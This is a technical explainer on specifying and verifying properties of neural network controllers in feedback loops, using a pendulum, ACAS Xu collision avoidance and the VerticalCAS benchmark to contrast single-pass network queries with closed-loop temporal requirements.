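# Specifying closed-loop and temporal properties of neural network controllers

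## A neural network in a feedback loop and what is required of it

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements of the machine's state into commands for its motors, rudders or valves. In a neural network control system, the controller is a trained neural network. The rest of the machine, together with the physics acting on it, is called the plant. The network and the plant form a loop. The network takes in the plant's state and outputs a command, the command acts on the plant, and the plant moves to a new state, which goes back into the network.

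The requirements for such a system concern the whole loop. For example, a robot should reach its destination without hitting anything, and a pendulum should stay up. Yet much of the formal analysis of neural networks has looked at networks in isolation, for instance at image classifiers, as *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) pointed out. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling et al., 2022) separates the two tasks. Open-loop verification checks a single-pass property, which relates a network's inputs to its outputs in one evaluation. Closed-loop verification checks how the plant and the controller behave together over time. VNN-LIB is the common query language for single-pass properties, while signal temporal logic (STL) is a logic for behaviour over time.

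### The loop, with a pendulum

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe twelve benchmark systems on which research groups compare their closed-loop verification tools each year. One of the simplest is a pendulum. A ball of mass $m$ sits at the end of a massless beam of length $L$, and a motor at the pivot applies a torque $u$. The angle $\theta$ counts from the upward vertical, so $\theta = 0$ is upright and gravity pulls the ball away from there. With friction coefficient $c$ the equation of motion is

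$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g}{L}\sin\theta + \frac{1}{mL^2}\,(u - c\,\dot\theta).$$

The benchmark sets $m = L = 0.5$, $c = 0$ and $g = 1$, so the equation of motion is $\ddot\theta = 2\sin\theta + 8u$. The state $x$ is the pair of angle and angular velocity, $(\theta, \dot\theta)$, which determines the future motion when combined with the torque applied from then on.

The network $N$ takes the state and returns a torque. It cannot do so at every instant, and *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) gives the usual remedy, a zero-order hold, also known as sample-and-hold. The controller reads the state once per control period, and its output stays constant until the next reading. For the pendulum the control period $\Delta$ is 0.05 seconds, so

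$$u(t) = N(x(k\Delta)) \quad\text{for } k\Delta \le t < (k+1)\Delta, \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

Kochdumper and colleagues express the same thing by treating the torque as an extra state variable with $\dot u = 0$ inside each period, which the network resets at the sampling instants. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) adds the practical condition that the network must finish computing within one period.

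The sample-and-hold affects which system a claim is about. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) considers the limit in which the control period shrinks towards zero and the controller reacts continuously. Immrax, one of the four tools in the 2026 comparison, supports only this continuous feedback, and Sasaki and colleagues note that its developers therefore interpret every benchmark without the sample-and-hold. The two loops will often behave alike when the control period is short, but proving a property of one does not prove it of the other.

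There is a second simplification in common use, which replaces the differential equation by a step-by-step rule. Sasaki and colleagues obtain the discrete-time version of a benchmark $\dot x = f(x)$ by forward Euler integration, $x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))\,\Delta t$. For the pendulum this gives

$$\theta(k+1) = \theta(k) + 0.05\,\dot\theta(k), \qquad \dot\theta(k+1) = \dot\theta(k) + 0.05\,\bigl(2\sin\theta(k) + 8u(k)\bigr).$$

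Suppose the pendulum starts at rest at $\theta = 1$ with the motor off. After one Euler step the angle is still exactly 1, because the rule updates the angle using the old velocity, which was zero. The real pendulum has tipped to about 1.002 by then. The error is small here, but it can build up over many steps. The discrete model also has no states between steps, which matters more for some requirements than for others.

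### Trajectories and reachable sets

A trajectory is the curve of states (in discrete time, the sequence of states) that the closed loop passes through from one initial state. If the plant and controller are deterministic, each initial state has exactly one trajectory. Because the exact initial state is unknown, a requirement comes with a set of possible initial states, called the initial set. For the pendulum, this set is $\theta \in [1.0, 1.175]$ and $\dot\theta \in [0, 0.2]$, which means the beam starts between 57 and 67 degrees from upright and is either still or slowly falling further.

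Many models also include a disturbance, an outside influence $w(t)$ about which the engineer knows only that it stays within some set $\mathcal{W}$. The model of a small car in the ARCH-COMP benchmarks has an error of at most $10^{-4}$ in its acceleration. The error may vary in any way within that bound, so one initial state has a trajectory for each possible disturbance signal, and a requirement has to hold for all of these trajectories.

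The reachable set at time $t$ collects the states that all these trajectories occupy at that time. Kochdumper and colleagues write $\xi(t, x_0, w)$, leaving out the control law, for the state at time $t$ after a start in $x_0$ under disturbance $w$, and define

$$\mathcal{R}(t) = \{\, \xi(t, x_0, w) \;:\; x_0 \in \mathcal{X}_0,\; w(s) \in \mathcal{W} \text{ for all } s \in [0,t] \,\}.$$

The reachable set over a time interval is the union of the reachable sets at each time in the interval. In discrete time, step numbers replace $t$. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) treats both discrete-time and sampled-data plants and finds no essential difference between them for reachability analysis, given a method for bounding the network's outputs.

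For general nonlinear plants, nobody can compute $\mathcal{R}(t)$ exactly, so tools compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the true one. For each control period, the method of Kochdumper and colleagues encloses all the torques the network can produce from the current set of states, pairs states with torques, and encloses all the states the plant can reach from those pairs by the next sampling instant.

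Because the enclosure over-approximates the reachable states, every trajectory avoids an unsafe region if the enclosure does. If the enclosure overlaps the region, the system may still be safe, because the overlap may contain only states that no trajectory visits. This happened with a spacecraft docking benchmark in the 2026 comparison. The simulated runs seemed stable for the whole 40 seconds, but the set computed by CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, grew too large to show whether the spacecraft was safe, so the results table lists the outcome as "unknown".

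### Six requirements

All the usual closed-loop requirements are conditions on trajectories, with a silent "for every initial state and every disturbance" in front.

An avoid requirement forbids an unsafe set for the length of a horizon. In the ARCH-COMP attitude control benchmark, a rotating rigid body must keep out of a certain box of angular velocities and orientations for 3 seconds. A remain requirement is the mirror image: the trajectory stays in a given set throughout a bounded time window. Staying in a set is the same as avoiding everything outside it, so the difference lies in which of the two sets is easier to write down. The pendulum has a remain requirement with a delayed start,

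$$\forall t \in [0.5, 1]:\ \theta(t) \in [0, 1].$$

Nearly all the initial angles lie above 1, so the controller has half a second, ten control periods, to bring the beam in. After that it must keep the beam between upright and 1 radian for another half second. (In the results table this instance carries the label "reach". The formula is the safer guide.)

A reach requirement sets a goal and a deadline. For example, the small car must enter a box around the origin within 10 seconds. Trajectories may arrive at different times, as long as each meets the deadline. A reach-avoid requirement says that every trajectory must enter the goal set by the deadline and never enter the unsafe set, as when a robot has to drive past an obstacle to a goal region.

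Reach-and-stay also requires the trajectory to remain in the goal after arriving, which can be specified in more than one way. The ARCH-COMP cart-pole benchmark, in which a cart balances a pole, allows 8 seconds for settling and then requires position, angle and angular velocity to stay within 0.001 of zero from second 8 to second 10. A looser version would accept any two seconds within these bounds that begin by second 8. A controller that stays within the bounds from second 1 to second 3 and then lets the pole fall would satisfy the looser version but fail the benchmark.

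The last type has no time limit. A set is invariant if no trajectory starting from any state in it ever leaves. A safe set need not be invariant even if all trajectories from a smaller initial set stay inside it forever, because trajectories from other states in the safe set may leave.

If a requirement with a bounded horizon fails, a single finite trajectory can always show it. For avoid or remain, one violating moment is enough, and the run can stop there. For reach, the run has to continue to the deadline without ever entering the goal. For the looser version of reach-and-stay, it has to continue until every permitted stay has failed. A finite run that starts inside the set and leaves it also refutes an invariance claim, but nobody can say in advance how long that run must be, and no number of finite runs can confirm the claim. When a reach requirement has no deadline, a finite run can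 show that a trajectory satisfies it but can't refute it, because the trajectory might still arrive later.

If the pendulum's state is recorded only at the control instants, a recorded state in the unsafe set still refutes an avoid requirement. But the trajectory may enter the unsafe set or cross the goal between samples. A record with no unsafe state therefore does not establish that even this one trajectory meets the avoid requirement, and a record with no state in the goal does not refute a reach requirement in continuous time.

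Numerical error is another reason for care. A simulated trajectory only approximates a true one, so simulations are not sound. When a random simulation in CORA violates the specification, the tool recomputes that run with reachability analysis before it reports a violation. Sasaki and colleagues report a violation verified this way for one of the two double-pendulum controllers, the one named "more robust".

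### Writing the requirements in signal temporal logic

Prose leaves room for doubt about windows and deadlines, and STL removes most of it. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced the logic, and the same two researchers gave a fuller account, with applications to electronic circuits, in Maler and Ničković, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*. A signal is a function from time to values, so a trajectory is a signal. The grammar of formulas, leaving out the operators that refer to the past, is

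$$\varphi ::= p \;\mid\; x \circ c \;\mid\; \neg\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2 \;\mid\; \varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_I\,\varphi_2$$

Here $p$ is a true-or-false signal, $x$ is a real-valued one, $\circ$ is a comparison such as $\le$ or $>$, $c$ is a constant, and $I$ is a time interval such as $[0, 5]$ or $[0, \infty)$. "And" and "implies" come from $\neg$ and $\vee$ in the usual way. Each formula is true or false of a signal at a time $t$:

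- $x \circ c$ is true at $t$ if the value of $x$ at $t$ passes the comparison.
- $\neg\varphi$ and $\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2$ have their ordinary meaning at $t$.
- $\varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_I\,\varphi_2$, "until", is true at $t$ if there is a time $t'$ in $t + I$ at which $\varphi_2$ is true, and $\varphi_1$ is true at every time strictly between $t$ and $t'$.

The two most common operators are abbreviations. "Eventually" is $\mathbf{F}_I\,\varphi = \text{true}\;\mathbf{U}_I\,\varphi$, which means that $\varphi$ is true at some time in $t + I$. "Always" is $\mathbf{G}_I\,\varphi = \neg\,\mathbf{F}_I\,\neg\varphi$, which means that $\varphi$ is true at every time in $t + I$. A signal satisfies a formula if the formula is true at time 0. The formula also has a numerical robustness value, whose sign indicates whether the signal satisfies it and whose magnitude indicates by what margin.

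The pendulum requirement becomes $\mathbf{G}_{[0.5,1]}(\theta \ge 0 \wedge \theta \le 1)$. In discrete time the window runs from step 10 to step 20, so the formula constrains eleven states. If "unsafe", "safe" and "goal" abbreviate the formulas that describe those sets, the six requirements look like this:

| Requirement | STL formula | A finite run that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid, horizon $H$ | $\mathbf{G}_{[0,H]}\,\neg\text{unsafe}$ | enters the unsafe set by time $H$ |
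| Remain, window $[a,b]$ | $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\text{safe}$ | is outside the safe set at some moment of the window |
| Reach, deadline $d$ | $\mathbf{F}_{[0,d]}\,\text{goal}$ | stays outside the goal up to and including $d$ |
| Reach-avoid, deadline $d$ | $\mathbf{F}_{[0,d]}\,\text{goal} \wedge \mathbf{G}_{[0,d]}\,\neg\text{unsafe}$ | enters the unsafe set by $d$, or misses the goal up to $d$ |
| Reach-and-stay, deadline $d$, stay $h$ | $\mathbf{F}_{[0,d]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,h]}\,\text{goal}$ | lasts until $d+h$ and contains no stay of length $h$ that begins by $d$ |
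| Invariant set | $\text{safe} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{[0,\infty)}\,\text{safe}$, from every initial state | starts inside and leaves at any later time |

The reach-and-stay formula is the looser version. The cart-pole benchmark's formula, $\mathbf{G}_{[8,10]}\,\text{goal}$, has the form of a remain requirement. Maler and Ničković use the nested pattern to require that, whenever a trigger rises in a circuit, the size of a signal falls below 1 within 600 time units and then stays there for at least 300. Intervals in a nested formula add up, so checking one such response requires a recording that extends 900 units past the trigger.

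One can also write reach-avoid with "until", as $\neg\text{unsafe}\;\mathbf{U}_{[0,d]}\,\text{goal}$. This is weaker than the formula in the table because the trajectory only has to avoid the unsafe set until it reaches the goal, rather than until the end of the horizon.

Even the weaker formula can mean different things, because definitions of "until" differ on whether $\varphi_1$ must be true at the first and last moments. Under the definition above, $\varphi_1$ need not be true at $t$ or at the moment when $\varphi_2$ comes true. *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Serizawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) uses discrete time and requires $\varphi_1$ at both moments. If the goal region overlaps an obstacle, a robot that first enters both at the same step satisfies the formula under the first definition but not the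 second. The paper's intervals are also always bounded, so its version of the logic has no formula for invariance. However, its atomic conditions can be any inequality $h(x) > 0$, not just a comparison of one variable with a constant. The docking benchmark needs something like this because its speed limit grows with the distance between the two spacecraft.

A recording must cover a formula's whole time horizon for the verdict to be meaningful. In the semantics of Maler and Ničković, "eventually" fails if the awaited event does not happen before the signal ends. "Always" is the negation of an "eventually", so it holds if no violation happens before the signal ends. A pendulum run that stops at 0.4 seconds satisfies $\mathbf{G}_{[0.5,1]}(\dots)$ trivially, because it contains no moment at which the condition could fail.

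An STL formula also does not specify the plant, the network or the initial set. It classifies one signal at a time. The closed-loop property is the claim that every trajectory of a particular loop, from a particular initial set, satisfies the formula, so whoever states the property must specify the loop and the set separately. Maler and Ničković check simulated signals one by one and state that this catches faults but does not guarantee correctness.

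### What a VNN-LIB 1.0 query looks like

In VNN-LIB, the network is stored in a separate file in the exchange format ONNX, and the query is a short text in the syntax of SMT-LIB, an established language for automated logic solvers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes the convention of version 1.0, in which variables beginning with X are the elements of the network's input, variables beginning with Y are the elements of its output, and the query is a list of assertions about them. Version 1.0 assumes one network with one input and one output (each may have many elements). Version 2.0 lifts this restriction, so users can write several steps of a loop as several copies of the network.

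For the pendulum controller, X_0 would be the angle, X_1 the angular velocity and Y_0 the torque. A sensible thing to require is that from every state in the initial set the motor pushes back harder than gravity pulls. Gravity contributes $2\sin\theta$ to the acceleration, never more than 2, and the motor contributes $8u$, so a torque below $-0.25$ is sufficient at any angle. The query is

```
; the initial set
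(assert (>= X_0 1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.175))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 0.2))

; the torque is NOT below -0.25
(assert (>= Y_0 -0.25))
```

The last line must negate the requirement because a solver searches for one input that makes all the assertions in the file true, where the Y values are the network's outputs for the X values. The query is satisfiable if such an input exists and unsatisfiable otherwise.

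*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) states the requirement as $\forall x:\ P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$, where $P$ is a precondition on inputs and $Q$ a postcondition on outputs. VNN-LIB has no "for all", so the user writes down the violation by hand, as $P(x) \wedge \neg Q(f(x))$, and the solver looks for an $x$ that satisfies it. The requirement holds if the answer is "unsatisfiable". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the same reading in the rules of the annual solver competition, where a specification defines counterexamples to the property. A claimed violation is easy to check, because the organisers can run the network on the reported input and see whether the assertions hold. When tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on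 the tool that claims a violation.

The negation is easy to get wrong. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) presents the standard in the positive form, with a postcondition that describes the safe outputs. In its example, a network suggests an acceleration for a car, and the property is that the output lies between $-3$ and 1 for all speeds and distances in certain ranges. Copying those inequalities unchanged into a competition file reverses the verdict, because the solver finds some ordinary input with an acceptable acceleration and returns "satisfiable", which counts as a violation under the competition's rules. The correct file asserts that the output is below $-3$ *or* above 1, since the negation of two joint bounds is a disjunction. Nothing in the file shows which form its writer intended, and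 Roy and colleagues list the missing formal semantics among the main defects of version 1.0.

If the pendulum query is unsatisfiable, every first torque outweighs gravity. A network that always returned $-0.3$ would pass, but with that torque a pendulum that starts at 1.175 radians, falling at 0.2 radians per second, is at about 1.2 radians after half a second, which is outside the permitted range. A network that always returned $-2$ would also pass, but it would push the pendulum through the upright position and out on the other side within the half second.

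## Aircraft collision avoidance: input-output properties and the encounter they leave out

The controller that applies a constant torque of −0.3 satisfied the pendulum query but still let the beam fall out of range. A better query might have ruled out that controller, but no query about a network alone can be equivalent to a requirement on the closed loop. We can show this with a very small network.

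### One network, two plants

Take the network

$$N(x) = \max(0,-x) - \max(0,x),$$

which needs two ReLU units (a ReLU unit leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero). For positive $x$ only the second term is nonzero, for negative $x$ only the first, and either way $N(x) = -x$. Connect this network to a plant with a single state variable, and require that $|x|$ stays at most 1 at every step, from every initial state in $[-1, 1]$. Here are two possible plants:

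$$x(k+1) = 1.5\,x(k) + N(x(k)) = 0.5\,x(k), \qquad x(k+1) = 2.5\,x(k) + N(x(k)) = 1.5\,x(k).$$

With a factor of 1.5, every step halves the state, so the requirement always holds. With a factor of 2.5, a state of 0.8 moves to 1.2, which immediately violates the requirement.

The assertions in a VNN-LIB 1.0 query about $N$ constrain X_0 and Y_0, and the answer depends only on whether some pair $(x, N(x))$ satisfies them. The network file is the same for both plants, so every query has the same answer for both. The requirement holds for one plant and fails for the other, so no query or combination of queries is equivalent to it.

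The query does not include a plant, so it has no next state. This means "always" has no time steps to range over, and the network never runs on the result of its first output. Checking a single step by hand would not replace repeated evaluation. With the factor 2.5, every start between −0.6 and 0.6 is still within bounds after one step, but 0.6 moves to 0.9 and then to 1.35, which is out of bounds.

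Despite this argument, an engineer who knows the plant can derive a condition on the network that is sufficient for the requirement. With the factor 1.5, for example, the state stays within bounds if $|1.5x + N(x)| \le 1$ for all $x$ in $[-1,1]$. But the query does not contain this derivation, so if someone later changes the plant, the query's answer stays the same and no longer proves anything about the loop. The argument also assumes that the network file contains only the controller, so it does not apply if the file includes the plant.

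### Input-output properties of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks one other aircraft, the intruder, and issues turn advisories to its own aircraft, the ownship. Its developers computed the advisories in advance and stored them in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified avionics hardware had enough memory for it. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, to replace the table. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced a solver for networks of this kind and tried it on all 45.

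Each network has five inputs: the distance $\rho$ between the aircraft, the bearing $\theta$ of the intruder from the ownship's nose, the intruder's heading $\psi$ relative to the ownship's, and the two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict" (no turn), weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It selects one of 45 networks using the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time $\tau$ until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which the designers reduced to nine values.

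Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, three of which are typical. Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second.

| Property | Situation | Input bounds | Required output | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi_1$ | Intruder distant and much slower | $\rho \ge 55947.691$, $v_{own} \ge 1145$, $v_{int} \le 60$ | Clear-of-conflict score at most 1500 | Holds for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
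| $\phi_3$ | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | $\rho$ from 1500 to 1800, $\theta$ within 0.06 of zero, $\psi$ at least 3.10, $v_{own} \ge 980$, $v_{int} \ge 960$ | Clear of conflict does not have the lowest score | Holds for all 42 networks tested |
| $\phi_4$ | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | Same $\rho$ and $\theta$, $\psi = 0$, $v_{own} \ge 1000$, $700 \le v_{int} \le 800$ | Clear of conflict does not have the lowest score | Holds for all 42 networks tested |

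As with the pendulum query, "unsatisfiable" meant that the property held. For $\phi_1$, the solver took 394,517 seconds in total, about four and a half days.

Two of the other properties failed, and in both cases deciding whether the violation mattered required knowledge from outside the query. Property $\phi_2$ has the same input bounds as $\phi_1$ and requires that clear of conflict never has the worst score. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues report that this later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Property $\phi_8$ requires that, after a weak left turn and with a large vertical separation, the network either continues the weak left turn or issues clear of conflict. Its violation exposed a real discrepancy with the lookup table. Simulations had also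 shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining.

These networks are still a standard test. Kaulen and colleagues list ACAS Xu in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2025, which admits a benchmark only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. All seven ranked tools entered the ACAS Xu benchmark. The networks have about 13,000 parameters, while the competition's largest image classifier has 138 million. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, an example added in R2026a, covers all the VNN-LIB properties in the benchmark.

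### How much time a correct advisory leaves

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) uses $\phi_3$ as its example of a property that does not make the system safe. Safety also depends on how the aircraft responds to a turn command and on later advisories, which may differ.

If two aircraft in the region of $\phi_3$ are at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision is unavoidable whatever the network does. Bak and Tran define such a collision as less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and no vertical separation. In this region the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship about 22 feet sideways in that time, and the small offsets in bearing and heading that $\phi_3$ allows add at most about 150 feet, so the aircraft still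 pass within 500 feet of each other. $\phi_3$ is a reasonable sanity check, since a network that fails it has no response to an aircraft dead ahead, but passing it is not evidence that the response comes in time.

A collision is easier to avoid in the region of $\phi_4$. If the gap closes at only 200 feet per second, a strong turn can prevent the collision, because an aircraft flying at 1,000 feet per second moves 500 feet sideways in about four and a half seconds. But $\phi_4$ covers only one evaluation, and the controller runs once a second, so the turn lasts that long only if the next four evaluations continue it. Those evaluations take place in new states and possibly in a different network, because the previous advisory has changed.

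### The encounter, computed backwards

Bak and Tran modeled the closed loop with all 45 networks. In their model, the intruder flies straight at constant speed. The ownship also keeps a constant speed, follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and has perfect sensors. Ownship speeds range from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. Every encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's operating range. The avoid requirement is that no encounter ever leads to a near mid-air collision, with no time limit. Proofs for unbounded time usually need other methods, but here either the encounter ends or the aircraft fly apart.

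To cover all encounters, Bak and Tran first changed the controller slightly so that it rounds the state to a grid before the network runs, which they call state quantization. The grid initially has steps of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. For a given previous advisory and $\tau$, all states in one grid cell then lead to the same advisory, so one run of the network determines the advisory for the whole cell.

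Bak and Tran then worked backwards from the collisions. They split the set of all near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 pieces, computed exactly which states lead into each piece one second later, and kept only the states in which the rounded controller issues the advisory in question. They then repeated this step, going back one second at a time. If no earlier states remain, no encounter ends in that piece. If some earlier state lies beyond 60,760 feet, the rounded system has an encounter that ends in a near mid-air collision, and they replayed it with the original controller, without rounding. If the replay was safe, they halved the grid steps one after another and searched again.

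Over the full range of speeds, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the first collisions it found also occurred when replayed with the original networks. In one of them, the intruder flies at 1,113 feet per second and the ownship at 140. The controller orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest extending the operating range, which would probably mean retraining the networks, or adding a "do not turn" advisory.

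Another encounter is worse because the collision avoidance system causes the collision. A fast intruder approaches from behind, and the ownship, flying at 114 feet per second, is already moving clear of its path. If both aircraft flew straight from the published starting state, they would pass more than 4,000 feet apart. After seven seconds, with the intruder still 54,540 feet away, the controller commands a weak right turn. It keeps turning the ownship right until the aircraft are 253.5 feet apart, 61 seconds after the start.

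None of the ten properties covers any state of this encounter. Properties $\phi_1$ to $\phi_4$, $\phi_8$ and $\phi_{10}$ apply only when the ownship is much faster than it is here, and $\phi_5$ and $\phi_9$ only when the intruder is much slower. Property $\phi_6$ applies only to nearly opposite headings, and $\phi_7$ only to a network for large vertical separations. One could add a property for the moment of the first turn, but it would be hard to say which advisory is right for an intruder ten miles behind without working out what would happen after each one.

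A third encounter, with a slow intruder, shows a fault in the connection between plant and network. The advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the bearing $\theta$ crosses the direction directly behind the ownship. There, the network's input $\theta$ jumps between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ even though the geometry changes smoothly. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the collision.

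The loop also includes a rule, outside any single network, that selects which network to run according to $\tau$. Katz and colleagues give 40 seconds as the sixth of the nine $\tau$ values, while Bak and Tran give 50. In an encounter that Bak and Tran list second by second, the controller changes networks at 55 and 35 seconds, halfway between 50 and its neighbours 60 and 20, so their analysis did use 50. With 40, a different network would have run in ten of that encounter's 76 steps. Which value is right doesn't affect whether the ten properties hold, because no network takes $\tau$ as an input.

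### What the collisions imply, and what the proof covers

Bak and Tran's assumptions about sensors, pilots and the intruder all favour the system. A more realistic model would add encounters with noise, delay and a turning intruder, and would still include the ideal encounters. A collision under ideal conditions therefore shows that the requirement fails in the realistic model too. A proof of safety under ideal conditions would not carry over, because it does not cover the added encounters.

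Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system is safe in a restricted case, with a finer grid and the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. It covers only the rounded controller, and they point out that the original one could still be unsafe. At slightly lower ownship speeds, between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system. It occurred at 964.1 feet per second, with a final distance of 498.5 feet, just under the 500-foot threshold.

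The proof also covers only whole seconds, because the analysis checks for collisions once a second. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger circle in 0.42 seconds, which could fall entirely between two checks. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

Random simulation would probably have missed the more unusual cases. Earlier work on the networks had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, so Bak and Tran ran batches of the same size under their own assumptions. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained an average of 17.07 near mid-air collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When vertical separation ran out during the encounter, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, no collision involved an ownship faster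 than 452.3 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 881.6. The starting states were spread evenly over the whole operating range, so these frequencies do not estimate risk in real traffic.

The result shows that one set of 45 networks, trained to reproduce the lookup table of an early prototype, violates the safety requirement. It does not show that ACAS Xu as installed in any aircraft has these faults. Bak and Tran did not run the lookup table in the loop, so the faults may have come from the compression or may already have been in the policy that the networks imitate.

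Developers usually judge such systems by comparing the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions, such as the one with the intruder from behind. The avoid requirement, by contrast, forbids every collision. That is probably too strict for a real aircraft, since no advisory can guarantee escape from a faster intruder that manoeuvres to hit it. The strict requirement is fair to try in Bak and Tran's model because the intruder flies straight.

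### VerticalCAS and the pilot's choice

Bak and Tran's ownship obeys each advisory exactly, but the pilot in VerticalCAS, one of the twelve benchmarks in the 2026 ARCH-COMP comparison, has some freedom. VerticalCAS issues advisories about climbing and descending, again once a second. The state consists of the intruder's altitude $h$ relative to the ownship, the ownship's climb rate $\dot h_0$, the time $\tau$ until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. There are nine advisories and nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Each network takes $h$, $\dot h_0$ and $\tau$ and returns nine scores, one per advisory. The system issues the advisory with the highest score, whereas ACAS Xu issues the one with the lowest.

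An advisory does not fix the ownship's acceleration $\ddot h_0$. After "do not descend", for example, the pilot may choose $g/4$, $7g/24$ or $g/3$, where $g$ is 32.2 feet per second squared. After "clear of conflict" the choices are $-g/8$, 0 and $g/8$. For some of the stronger advisories there is only one value. If the advisory repeats the previous one and the climb rate already complies with it, the acceleration is zero. Sasaki and colleagues print the update for one step of $\Delta\tau = 1$ second as

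$$h(k+1) = h(k) - \dot h_0(k)\,\Delta\tau - 0.5\,\ddot h_0(k)\,\Delta\tau^2,$$
$$\dot h_0(k+1) = \dot h_0(k) + \ddot h_0(k)\,\Delta\tau, \qquad \tau(k+1) = \tau(k) + \Delta\tau.$$

The last equation has the wrong sign. The intruder is approaching, and according to the accompanying text, $\tau$ decreases by one each second. Starting from 25, it should therefore reach 15 after ten steps, but the printed equation gives 35. CORA's plots also run from about 25 down to 15, so the equation should be $\tau(k+1) = \tau(k) - \Delta\tau$. Changing the sign of $\Delta\tau$ instead would also reverse the motion in the other equations. Because $\tau$ is an input to the networks, anyone who implemented the printed equation would be testing the controller on an intruder that recedes.

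Another slip is that the advisories include climbing at "1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound. The intended unit is presumably feet per minute, which makes the rate 25 feet per second. At 1500 ft/s, an aircraft could not comply in ten steps, and the rule that sets the acceleration to zero would never apply for that advisory.

The requirement itself is that, at each step from 1 to 10,

$$h(k) > 100 \quad\text{or}\quad h(k) < -100,$$

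for all possible choices of acceleration by the pilot. The initial altitude $h(0)$ lies between −133 and −129 feet, so the intruder is just below, and the ownship is descending towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second.

Sasaki and colleagues describe this as staying out of the near mid-air collision zone, which they define as less than 100 feet of vertical and less than 500 feet of horizontal separation. The formula contains only the vertical condition, requiring the ownship to keep more than 100 feet of vertical distance during the first ten seconds after the system starts. This is a sensible early target, but violating it is not yet a near mid-air collision, because at step 10 the aircraft are still 15 seconds from losing their horizontal separation. A trajectory that satisfies the formula may still lead to a near mid-air collision, because the aircraft reach each other at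 around step 25 and the requirement ends at step 10.

The tools did not check the requirement for all pilot choices either. For tools that cannot handle all the choices efficiently, the benchmark offers two fixed strategies. The "middle" pilot always takes the middle acceleration, and the "worst" pilot always takes the one that brings the ownship closer to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach ran both strategies and agreed on all eight verdicts. JuliaReach ran only the middle strategy, and its four verdicts matched theirs. immrax did not attempt the benchmark. The last column of the table shows what these results imply for the requirement as written.

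| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | "Middle" pilot | "Worst" pilot | All pilot choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Holds | Holds | Not settled |
| −22.5 | Holds | Violated | False |
| −25.5 | Violated | Violated | False |
| −28.5 | Violated | Violated | False |

A violation under either strategy disproves the requirement, because both pilots make only permitted choices. The requirement as written covers all four climb rates together, so it is false. The check mark for the middle pilot at −22.5 is correct for that pilot, but it does not show that the written requirement holds.

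A hand calculation for −22.5 shows how narrow the difference is. In it, the ownship starts 129 feet above the intruder, and the advisories allow accelerations of $g/4$, $7g/24$ and $g/3$ at each of the first three steps. The middle pilot accelerates at $7g/24$, and the vertical distance shrinks to 102.8 feet at step 2 and then grows. The worst pilot accelerates at $g/4$, only 1.3 feet per second squared less, and the distance falls to 97.7 feet at step 3.

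At −19.5 even the worst pilot keeps the required distance, and it is tempting to conclude that every other pilot does too. For a fixed sequence of advisories that would be true. Writing out the update gives

$$h(k) = h(0) - k\,\dot h_0(0) - \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\bigl(k - j - \tfrac12\bigr)\,\ddot h_0(j),$$

and every acceleration in the sum has a positive coefficient. As long as the intruder is below, choosing the lowest permitted acceleration at each step therefore brings it closest.

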